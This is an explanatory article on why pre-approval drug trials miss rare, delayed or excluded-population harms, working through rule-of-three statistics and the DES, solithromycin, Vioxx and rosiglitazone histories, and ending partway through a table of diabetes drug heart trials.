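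In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior officials also expressed concern about how the FDA had developed and announced its single-trial policy. A critic quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* called the policy inconsistent with the FDA's recent decisions to reject drugs and ask for more evidence.

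In the same month, the agency went further for treatments tailored to individual patients, proposing a "plausible mechanism" framework (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). Some of these treatments may suit only a handful of people, so a conventional Phase III trial may be impossible. In September 2026, the FDA also launched a pilot programme that pairs drug companies with research institutions to bring new medicines into human trials sooner (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026).

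With fewer trials before approval, more of the evidence has to come afterwards. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects that companies may be required to collect more data once their drugs are on sale, especially for individualised therapies that reach the market with little safety data. Evidence gathered after approval is usually weaker. Patients who can get a drug from their own doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and without a control group, one extra death in every 220 patients is very hard to detect. Dropping a pivotal trial also means that researchers closely watch hundreds or thousands fewer people before the drug goes on sale.

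## Why trials of a few thousand people miss rare and delayed harms

A drug can pass all three phases and go on sale with serious harms that nobody has noticed. Some are too rare to turn up among a few thousand patients. Others look like illnesses the patients might have had anyway, appear long after the trial has ended, or affect people the researchers did not enrol. Even careful doctors and honest companies miss these harms, because the harms a trial can reveal depend on how many people take part, who they are and how long researchers follow them.

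### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in some fraction *p* of the people who take it. Each patient has a 1−p chance of escaping, so the chance that all *n* patients in a trial escape is (1−p)ⁿ. If nobody in the trial suffers liver failure, researchers need to know how high *p* could still be. By convention they look for the rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

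(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1−p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A rate of 1 in 600 would still be compatible with the trial's result, and it would mean nearly 17,000 cases among ten million users.

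The chance of seeing at least one case in a trial is 1−(1−p)ⁿ, which gives the following figures.

| True rate of the harm | Chance of at least one case among 1,500 patients | Chance among 3,000 patients | Cases among ten million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% | 3% | 100 |

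A trial of 1,500 people would probably contain no sign of a harm that went on to injure 1,000 users.

Onakpoya explains in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* that researchers need 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction. But one case seldom convinces anyone, and for the same chance of seeing at least three, they need about 6,300 patients. Trial reports also do not always include adverse events that affect fewer than 2% of patients, or sometimes fewer than 5%. Onakpoya wants researchers to report all of them so that others can combine the results of several trials.

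### Harms that look like ordinary illness

The rule of three assumes that the harm never happens without the drug, but some harms, such as heart attacks, are common anyway. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year and a drug raises the rate to 1.5%, researchers will see many heart attacks in both groups and have to work out whether the difference is due to chance.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

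n = 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With rates of 1% and 1.5%, the formula gives about 7,700 people per group, all followed for a year. In a trial with 1,500 people per group, we would expect 15 heart attacks on placebo and 22 or 23 on the drug. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so the trial would have only a 23% chance of detecting the effect.

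Suppose a drug causes one extra heart attack for every 200 people who take it for a year, or 50,000 a year among ten million users. If nothing else caused heart attacks, researchers who gave 600 patients the drug for a year would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Because people also have heart attacks for other reasons, researchers need more than 15,000 people, split between a drug group and a comparison group, to detect the increase. That is about the size of torcetrapib's Phase III trial.

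The number of patients a trial needs depends heavily on how much the drug multiplies the existing risk. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) gives sample sizes for an outcome that affects one person in 1,000 without the drug. Researchers need about 1,060 people per group to detect a tenfold increase, but about 23,500 to detect a doubling. To detect the 43% increase in heart attacks that a later analysis attributed to the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, they would have needed about 30,000.

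### Harms that come too late

American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, from 1938 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature birth. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that two to four million pregnant women took it.

*Vaginal Adenocarcinoma*, a review of the disease, describes seven women aged 15 to 22 whom one Boston hospital treated for an unusual cancer of the vagina between 1966 and 1969. Vaginal cancer mostly affects women over 50. The gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and two colleagues added an eighth patient and compared the eight with 32 other women born in the same hospitals at about the same time. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken the drug DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had. They published the result in 1971, more than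 thirty years after doctors began prescribing it.

About one in 750 daughters exposed to DES before birth developed clear cell carcinoma, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a case report that reviews the history. If 1,500 pregnant women had taken DES in a trial, they would have had about 750 daughters, and researchers could have expected one case, about two decades later. Even a trial of a million women would have missed the cancer if the trial had ended when the babies were born. The daughters were bystanders, people a product can harm even though they never used it or enrolled in a trial of it.

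Nobody yet knows when the risk ends. The cancer is most common around age 20, with a smaller peak at about 42. White and colleagues used American cancer registries to compare women born between 1947 and 1971, when DES use was most common, with women born earlier. In the national data, the younger generation had 186 cases at ages 45 to 49, compared with about 58 expected at the earlier generation's rate. The estimate is very uncertain, and the comparison is crude. The registries do not record whose mothers took DES, so the researchers had to treat every woman born in those years as possibly exposed, which dilutes any effect of the drug.

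Adding patients to a short trial does not help it detect harms that appear only after longer use. If 6,000 people each take a drug for one month, researchers accumulate 500 patient-years of data but learn nothing about a harm that begins in the third month.

### People and uses the trials left out

Researchers often exclude patients who are frail, pregnant or taking other medicines, partly to protect them and partly to make the results easier to interpret. Suppose 2% of a drug's eventual users have a kidney disease that excluded patients from its trials, and the drug seriously harms one in 50 of those users. Among ten million users, 200,000 would have the disease and 4,000 of them would be seriously harmed. The trials would include none of these cases, however many other patients they enrolled. Thalidomide's American application had a similar gap because its only study in pregnant women covered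 late pregnancy.

Trials of solithromycin, an antibiotic that Cempra developed for pneumonia, show how exclusions can hide a risk that researchers already have reason to suspect. They left out people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Telithromycin, a closely related antibiotic already on the market, had caused severe and sometimes fatal attacks in such patients, according to an FDA briefing (2016). The trials also left out anyone who had reacted badly to an antibiotic in the macrolide family, which includes both drugs. These people might have been at particular risk, because one possible explanation for telithromycin's liver injuries was that earlier macrolide use had sensitised some patients.

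A trial can also miss a harm if later patients use the drug differently. In the large pneumonia trials, patients took solithromycin for five to seven days, and about 7% had a marked rise in a liver enzyme, twice the share on the comparison antibiotic. In a small trial for chronic lung disease, patients were due to take it for 28 days. Three of the first four had significant rises, and one became jaundiced. Four patients are too few to establish a rate, but the pneumonia trials had not tested treatment that long.

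### How many patients regulators ask for

The main international standard for the size of a drug's safety record is ICH E1, a guideline that European, American and Japanese regulators agreed on in the 1990s. It covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in total, with 300 to 600 of them treated for six months and 100 for a year.

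If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction within a year, the true yearly rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. The guideline does not require companies to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. It emphasises the first six months because of evidence that most adverse events begin in the first few months of treatment, though the regulators acknowledged that information on timing was incomplete.

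ICH E1 calls for more patients if, for example, animal studies or a related drug suggest a late harm. A company may also need more if the drug's benefit is small, or if the evidence of benefit comes from a surrogate endpoint. It may need fewer if the disease is rare.

Duijnhoven and colleagues examined 200 new medicines approved in the European Union from 2000 to 2010 to see how many patients companies study in practice. The last column below shows the result of applying the rule of three to their medians.

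| Type of medicine | Median number of people who took it before approval | Highest rate of a harm compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term use | 2,338 | 1 in 780 |
| Intermediate use, mostly cancer drugs | 878 | 1 in 290 |
| Short-term use | 1,315 | 1 in 440 |
| Orphan medicines, for rare diseases | 438 | 1 in 150 |

The counts include healthy volunteers who took a single dose, so they overstate how much the companies knew about treating patients. Roughly 80% of the medicines for long-term use met the guideline, but for 58% of them, fewer than 1,000 people had taken the drug for a year. The totals had hardly grown in two decades. An earlier study of successful British applications from 1987 to 1989 found a median of 1,480 people.

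The six medicines that regulators later suspended or withdrew had gone through somewhat larger trials than the rest, with a median of 2,161 people compared with 1,694. The difference could easily be due to chance, and six medicines are too few to show whether larger trials prevent withdrawals.

Many harms emerge after approval. In a 2017 *JAMA* study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had at least one new safety action. The 123 actions were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on an American drug label) and 59 safety communications to doctors and patients. Half of the affected drugs had their first action within 4.2 years of approval.

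Not all of these 71 approvals were mistakes. The FDA kept nearly all of the drugs on the market, and a safety communication may concern a risk that further research does not confirm. The count also excludes undetected harms. Safety actions were more common among drugs with accelerated approval and among those the FDA approved close to its review deadline. Haste may be part of the reason, but these drugs also differ from others in the diseases they treat and the evidence supporting them.

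### Solithromycin and the price of certainty

Cempra's application for solithromycin rested on about 920 pneumonia patients who had taken the drug. By the rule of three, a group that size could reveal harms affecting about 0.3% of patients or more, and the FDA gave the same figure. No patient in the large trials had serious liver failure, but raised liver enzymes worried the agency because of telithromycin's history. Nearly 3,400 patients had taken telithromycin before its approval, with few liver problems, but after it went on sale, doctors reported more than 40 cases of severe liver injury, including four deaths and one transplant. Solithromycin's early warning signs were stronger than telithromycin's had been.

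In November 2016 the FDA's advisers voted 13 to 0 that solithromycin worked and 12 to 1 that Cempra had not adequately characterised the liver risk. They still voted 7 to 6 that the benefits outweighed the risks, as HCPLive's *FDA Rejects Solithromycin for Bacterial Pneumonia* reports.

The FDA refused approval the following month. According to a statement by Cempra (2016), the agency suggested a study that would give the drug to about 9,000 more patients. If none of them suffered serious liver injury, the company could rule out a rate of 1 in 3,000 with 95% probability. This is the rule of three in reverse, since three times 3,000 is 9,000. The study also needed a comparison group, so total enrolment would have been larger.

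Even if the result were perfect, the FDA expected to limit Cempra's drug to patients with few other options and to require close monitoring after it went on sale. The agency later reduced the number of patients to 6,000, enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000, but Cempra said it would not start the study without outside funding (Scrip's *Solithera's Prospects Look Grim Following Complete Response Letter*).

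Requiring this many patients makes sense only when there is a specific reason for concern. If the FDA demanded 9,000 patients for every new antibiotic, companies would abandon many that were harmless. The FDA had reason for concern about solithromycin because a related drug had killed people and the company's own data contained a warning sign.

### Larger trials or earlier treatment

The French drug bulletin Prescrire argues for larger trials in general. Its article *Premarketing trials: too few patients* (2014) points out that the law sets no minimum number of participants, so companies tend to enrol only as many as they need to show that a drug works. Patients in ordinary care then bear the risk of any harms the trials missed. Prescrire considers thorough testing before approval the only real protection and does not accept surveillance as a substitute.

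Delaying a new drug also puts the patients who need it at risk. The Alliance for Patient Access, an advocacy group, responded to the *JAMA* findings by calling for better reporting of harms after approval, arguing that few patients would want slower access to treatment.

Whether a larger trial is worth the delay depends on how much good the drug does. Suppose a million people a year would take a new heart drug that saves one in 200 of them each year. Delaying approval by a year for a larger trial would lead to 5,000 deaths. If the drug also killed one user in 10,000 each year, and doctors took four years to discover this, it would kill 400 people in that time, far fewer than the delay would. But if the new drug were no better than existing ones, patients would lose nothing by waiting, and the larger trial might prevent those 400 deaths.

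Solithromycin was closer to the second case for most pneumonia patients, because it performed about as well as the comparison antibiotic, which was already on sale. It was most promising against bacteria that resist older macrolides, but few patients in its trials had such infections. So Cempra had not measured either the rare harm or the most valuable benefit very well.

Duijnhoven and colleagues take a position between Prescrire's and the patient group's. They doubt that patients and doctors would accept the delay that much larger trials would cause, but they want companies to follow 1,000 to 1,500 people on long-term treatment instead of the few hundred the guideline requires. If 1,500 patients went a year without a serious reaction, researchers could rule out yearly rates above 1 in 500. With 100 patients, they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 33.

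Their proposal also puts extra patients where they are most useful. Once a drug is on sale, doctors have a reasonable chance of noticing a rare and distinctive injury, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy adult. They are much less likely to notice that a common disease has become slightly more common. Comparison with a control group can reveal such an increase if the trial is large and long enough.

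The FDA's 2026 decision to accept one pivotal trial by default favours speed. Its leaders predicted lower costs for companies and faster access to drugs, although BioCentury doubts in *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) that drug development will surge. Suppose a company runs one year-long trial, with 750 patients on the drug and 750 on placebo, where it would once have run two. If no one taking the drug has a particular side effect, the highest rate compatible with that result doubles from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250. The chance of detecting a rise in heart attacks from 1% to 1.5% a year falls from 23% to 14%.

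## Vioxx and rosiglitazone, two drugs whose heart risks emerged after approval

The painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone both went on sale in the United States in 1999. Vioxx stayed on the market for five years before its maker withdrew it, and rosiglitazone for eleven before regulators suspended or restricted it. Heart attacks are common anyway, so individual doctors had little chance of noticing either risk. Researchers found the risks by comparing groups of patients, mostly in randomised trials. The evidence that Vioxx causes heart attacks is now strong, but specialists still disagree about whether rosiglitazone does.

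### Why a painkiller might cause clots

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, and COX-2 helps produce pain and inflammation. Because these drugs block COX-1, they can cause ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) gives an estimate of 16,500 American deaths a year from these complications. Merck designed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to block only COX-2 and so relieve pain without damaging the stomach.

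The two enzymes also have opposite effects on blood clotting. COX-1 produces thromboxane, which narrows blood vessels and makes platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) stick together. COX-2 is the main source of prostacyclin, which widens the vessels and keeps platelets apart. Naproxen blocks both enzymes, but Vioxx reduces prostacyclin without reducing thromboxane, which could make clots more likely.

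By 1999 researchers had measured a fall in prostacyclin in volunteers taking COX-2 inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes Vioxx, which suggested that these drugs might harm the heart. But *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) points out that COX-2 is present in the inflamed deposits that block arteries, so blocking it might have prevented heart disease. A trial was needed to show which effect was larger.

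### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Bombardier and colleagues ran a trial called VIGOR for Merck to find out whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. They randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Half the patients had at least nine months of follow-up. Patients on Vioxx had 2.1 serious stomach and upper-gut problems per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 for those on naproxen. The relative risk was 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.3 to 0.6.

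Heart attacks, however, were more common on Vioxx, affecting 0.4% of patients (17 people) compared with 0.1% (4 people) on naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a reduction on naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2 (0.1 to 0.7). Based on the same counts, the risk on Vioxx was 4.25 times the risk on naproxen (1.4 to 17.4). Strokes and deaths from cardiovascular causes were about equally common in the two groups.

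Naproxen, like aspirin, stops platelets from sticking together, so it might have protected the heart. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, its results alone could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or Vioxx was causing them. But to account for the whole difference in heart attacks between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of them, while low-dose aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents about a third at best.

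VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and two other cardiologists (2001) compared its Vioxx patients with the placebo groups of four trials of aspirin in people without known heart disease. About 0.74% of the Vioxx patients had a heart attack each year, against 0.52% of the people on placebo. The comparison was rough, because VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart disease. The cardiologists called for a trial designed to measure the danger.

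Merck's researchers replied with pooled data from more than 28,000 patients in 23 trials, in which Vioxx showed no significant excess risk except when compared with naproxen. Most of the trials were short, and few patients had heart attacks. The researchers also counted strokes and other vascular deaths together with heart attacks. If Vioxx mainly caused heart attacks, adding outcomes it did not affect would have made the increase look smaller. In 2002 the FDA added the VIGOR results to Vioxx's label, and Merck kept selling the drug.

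### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck also hoped that Vioxx would prevent polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In a trial called APPROVe, Bresalier and colleagues randomly assigned 2,586 people who had had polyps to take 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo for three years. Because the comparison group took a placebo this time, naproxen could not explain a difference between the groups. A blinded, independent committee checked each reported heart attack, stroke or other serious clot.

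| Period | Events on Vioxx (rate per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (rate per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |
| First 18 months | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Second 18 months | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

Heart attacks accounted for most of the difference, with 21 on Vioxx and 9 on placebo. Ten people died in each group. On 30 September 2004, about two months before the planned end, the investigators stopped the trial on the advice of its safety board and steering committee. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide the same day, after about 80 million people had taken it.

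The rates in APPROVe show why doctors had not noticed the problem. A doctor with 50 patients like those in the trial on Vioxx would have seen one extra heart attack, stroke or clot about every three years, and roughly as many that would have happened without the drug.

Merck said the risk appeared only after 18 months of use. This claim mattered for the many patients who had taken the drug for less time, and for the lawsuits that followed. But the figures for the first 18 months are compatible with either a doubling of risk or no increase. The contrast between the two periods came mainly from the placebo group, where the rate fell by two-thirds, probably by chance. The rate on Vioxx rose by less than a third. In 2006 the investigators corrected their article because the statistical test they had described gave a p-value of 0.07 for the change over time, not the 0.01 they had reported.

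The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), also covered the period after people stopped taking the tablets. Fifty-nine people on Vioxx and 34 on placebo had a heart attack or stroke or died from vascular causes. According to the news service HealthDay, the relative risk stayed broadly the same over time, which undermines the idea that the first 18 months were safe.

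### When the evidence was strong enough

Soon after the withdrawal, a team led from the University of Berne examined how early the danger was detectable. They used cumulative meta-analysis, adding trials in the order their results became available and recalculating the combined risk each time. By the end of 2000, 52 of 20,742 patients had had heart attacks, and the risk on Vioxx was 2.30 times that on the comparison treatments (1.22 to 4.33). Trials added in 2001 hardly changed the estimate. The team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

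More than 40% of those heart attacks came from VIGOR, so the argument still depended on how naproxen itself affected heart attack risk. The placebo-controlled trials gave a relative risk of 1.04, but the interval, 0.34 to 3.12, was too wide to settle much. The team therefore combined 11 observational studies of naproxen and found it was associated with 14% fewer heart attacks. A benefit of that size would reduce VIGOR's 4.25-fold difference only to about 3.7-fold. The studies funded by Merck tended to find more protection than the others.

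A later analysis avoided the naproxen problem by pooling only Merck's 30 placebo-controlled trials. It counted deaths from any cause as well as heart attacks, strokes and other clots. By December 2000, the rate on Vioxx was 2.18 times the rate on placebo, HealthDay reports. That estimate came from few events, and its confidence interval (0.93 to 5.81) included 1, meaning no difference from placebo. As more trials finished, the estimated increase was 35% in June 2001, 39% in April 2002 and 43% in September 2004. By April 2002, the interval was entirely above 1 (1.07 to 1.80).

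At the end of 2000, the FDA had good reason to demand a trial of heart risk or to restrict the high dose. By spring 2002, more than two years before the withdrawal, evidence of this risk from placebo-controlled trials met the usual statistical standard. Merck held the results of all these trials, and nobody outside the company could have done the same calculation from published articles.

David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated how much harm the delay had caused. They first searched the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, for patients who had had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death. The odds of either were 1.59 times as high for people taking Vioxx as for people taking celecoxib, a similar drug (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32). The records covered 1.4 million users of painkillers, but only 68 of the 8,143 patients with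 heart attacks or sudden deaths were taking Vioxx at the time.

Graham's team based its national estimate on about 107 million American prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. They assumed that the standard dose doubled the risk, as in APPROVe, and that the high dose multiplied it by five, as in the full VIGOR data. Without the drug, between 7.9 and 12.4 users in every 1,000 would have had a heart attack each year. The team estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, many of them fatal.

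These figures imply about 7.3 million patient-years of use. Almost half of the extra cases come from the high dose, for which the evidence was least precise. Using the Kaiser results instead of the two multipliers lowers the range to about 49,000 to 76,000. Even the lower figure would make Vioxx one of the most harmful drugs ever sold, but the exact toll is unknown.

### The three missing heart attacks

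The VIGOR article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking Vioxx. In December 2005, during lawsuits over the drug, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, published *Expression of Concern*, a formal warning about the article. An internal Merck memo dated July 2000 showed that at least two authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication. Including these cases raises the number of heart attacks among Vioxx patients from 17 to 20 and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.0 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.1).

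The omission affected the article's reassurances about lower-risk patients more than its main figures. Bombardier and colleagues had written that 4% of the patients should have been taking aspirin because of earlier heart disease or strokes, and that this group accounted for 38% of the patients with heart attacks. Among everyone else, they reported no significant difference in heart attacks between the drugs. In HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, Curfman said that the missing cases undercut the conclusion that only high-risk patients were in danger. He also said that a Merck editor had deleted data on heart attacks and deaths from a draft two days before the company submitted it.

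Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after the cut-off date it had set in advance, and that they "did not materially change any of the conclusions". The journal's editors objected that the cut-off for heart problems came a month before the one for stomach problems, so the article counted the drug's benefits for longer than its harms. Merck had reported all 20 heart attacks to the FDA before the article appeared, and the agency put the full count on its website in February 2001, but doctors who relied on the journal had an incomplete count.

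Merck also controlled other accounts of Vioxx. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, describes the ADVANTAGE trial of Vioxx, whose published report left out some deaths. Jeffrey Lisse, the report's first author, said that "Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and that the company wrote the first draft. He had relied on the cardiovascular data Merck showed him.

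The problem extended beyond Merck. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that researchers published six months of results suggesting that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers than older painkillers, although they already had the full 12 months of results, in which the advantage had disappeared.

### Rosiglitazone and 42 trials

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, makes the body more sensitive to insulin. The FDA approved it because it lowered blood sugar, a surrogate endpoint. High blood sugar damages small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes, and lowering it reliably reduces that damage. Lowering blood sugar has a much less predictable effect on heart attacks, yet cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes (Nissen and Wolski, 2007, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*). Steven Nissen had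 been one of Mukherjee's co-authors on Vioxx.

Nissen and Wolski found most of their data in an online registry that GSK had set up after a legal settlement with New York State over an antidepressant. Of the 35 trials they used from the registry, 26 had never appeared in a journal. They added FDA documents and two large published trials, bringing the total to 42. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 patients on other treatments or placebo.

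These totals give slightly *fewer* heart attacks per patient on rosiglitazone, 0.55% against 0.59%. But simply adding the trials together is misleading, because they differed in length, in the patients they enrolled and in how they divided them. One large trial that ran for years put twice as many people in the comparison groups as on rosiglitazone, which inflated the comparison total. Nissen and Wolski therefore compared patients only with others in the same trial. For each trial they calculated the number of heart attacks to expect on rosiglitazone if the drug had no effect (E) and subtracted it from the number observed (O). They then combined the differences:

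ln(odds ratio) = Σ(O − E) / ΣV

V is the variance, a measure of how much each trial's count could vary by chance. When an outcome is rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a relative risk. The odds ratio was 1.43 for heart attacks (1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for cardiovascular deaths (0.98 to 2.74).

The published confidence interval implies that ΣV is about 36 and the total of O − E is about 13. Patients on rosiglitazone had 86 heart attacks, compared with about 73 expected if the drug had no effect. The result would probably have lost its statistical significance if an expert committee had decided that three of the 86 were not heart attacks. In most of the trials, no such committee had checked the cases.

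Nissen and Wolski acknowledged many of the weaknesses in their analysis. The trials were mostly short and designed for other purposes, and the researchers had only summary data, so they could not tell when each heart attack happened. Their method also gives no weight to trials without events. *Rosiglitazone* (Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari, 2009) reanalysed the data because results from so few events can vary with the statistical method. According to the review *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, every reanalysis suggested some increase in risk, but with certain methods the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant.

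Patients who left the trials early may also have distorted the comparison. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes 54 rosiglitazone trials that the FDA considered in 2010. In two-thirds of them, the dropout rate was higher among comparison patients than among rosiglitazone patients. If researchers stopped counting heart attacks when a patient left, they observed the comparison patients for less time, which would make rosiglitazone look more dangerous than it was.

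In 2007 the FDA held that rosiglitazone's heart risk remained unclear, though it promised stronger warnings (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2007). In July its advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk of heart problems caused by poor blood supply, and 22 to 1 to keep it on sale.

### RECORD and its critics

GSK already had a long trial under way, called RECORD, which European regulators had required. It enrolled 4,447 people whose diabetes was not under control on metformin or a sulfonylurea, two older drugs. Half added rosiglitazone to their treatment, and the others took the two older drugs together. After an average of five and a half years, 321 people in the rosiglitazone group and 323 in the other had died of cardiovascular causes or been hospitalized for them. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in two groups over time, was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16).

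Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was about twice as common on rosiglitazone. For heart attacks, the hazard ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That range includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had reported. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* describes the trial as finding no increased risk of heart attack. The review *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease* calls the data on heart attacks inconclusive, which fits the numbers better.

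Critics also objected that the trial lacked blinding, so doctors' expectations could affect whether they sent a patient to hospital or reported a symptom. Events were much rarer than expected, which reduced the trial's power to detect a difference. In 2010 an FDA reviewer examined the case records and reported errors that mostly favoured rosiglitazone.

The FDA then had the Duke Clinical Research Institute reassess the events independently, and the results were close to the original ones. This answered the suspicion that biased judgments had produced RECORD's result, but the reassessment could not recover heart attacks that nobody had recorded or make the confidence interval much narrower.

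### Suspension, restriction and reversal

By 2010 the FDA had more evidence from ordinary care. An agency study of 227,571 older Americans in the Medicare insurance programme compared new users of rosiglitazone with new users of pioglitazone, a related drug. Strokes, heart failure and deaths were more common on rosiglitazone. The rate of heart attacks was 6% higher, a difference that chance could explain. The study did not randomly assign patients to the drugs, so other differences between the groups might have affected all these results.

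The FDA's advisers were divided that July. Twelve voted to withdraw rosiglitazone, ten to restrict it and strengthen its warnings, seven only to strengthen the warnings, and three to leave things as they were, with one abstention. On 23 September the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending the drug. The same day, the FDA announced that it would use powers Congress had granted in 2007 to limit new prescriptions to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs and had decided with their doctors not to take pioglitazone.

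The two agencies had much the same evidence, and the availability of pioglitazone made strict action easier to justify. In a large trial, pioglitazone reduced the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths by 16%, although its effect on the trial's main outcome was not statistically significant. Most patients could switch to another treatment, so regulators did not need proof that rosiglitazone caused heart attacks before limiting its use.

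After the Duke reassessment, the FDA lifted the prescribing restrictions in November 2013 and ended the remaining special safety programme in 2015. Rosiglitazone did not return to the European market, and few American doctors went back to prescribing it.

In 2020 Joshua Wallach and colleagues published an analysis in the *BMJ* using individual patient records that GSK had begun to share with outside researchers. The records covered 21,156 patients in 33 trials. For 29 of these trials they could compare the records with the summaries behind earlier analyses, and in 26 of them they found more heart attacks in the records. The odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51), and it fell to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) when they added trials for which they had only summaries. For heart failure it was 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09). Rosiglitazone therefore causes heart failure, and it may also raise the odds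 of a heart attack, but probably by less than the 43% that alarmed people in 2007.

Outside researchers needed 13 years to get from summaries to patient records, which GSK had held all along. In 2006 GSK gave the FDA its own pooled analysis, which found a 31% increase (1 to 70%) in heart problems caused by poor blood supply. The company and the agency therefore had a warning similar to Nissen and Wolski's about nine months before doctors and patients read theirs. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to failing to report some safety data on the drug to the FDA. Faster access to the records would have shown much sooner how uncertain the 43% figure was, though it might not have proved that rosiglitazone was dangerous.

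### Heart trials for new diabetes drugs

In December 2008 the FDA told companies that a new drug for type 2 diabetes had to lower blood sugar and also be shown not to unacceptably increase heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of these events had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

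The stricter limit requires far more evidence. For a drug with no effect on the heart, the number of events needed for a 90% chance of meeting a limit M is about

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

This gives about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, observing 611 events takes more than 30,000 patient-years. Companies shortened the wait by enrolling thousands of people who already had heart disease or a high risk of it. Under the staged limits, a company could sell a drug while collecting most of this evidence.

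The table gives results from five of the largest trials, all against placebo.

| Drug and trial | Patients | Hazard ratio for heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin, SAVOR-TIMI 53 (2013) | 16,492 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) | 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure |
| Sitagliptin, TECOS (2015) | 14,671 | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.10) | No increase in heart failure |
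| Empagliflozin, EMPA-REG OUTCOME (2015) | 7,020 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) | 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths |
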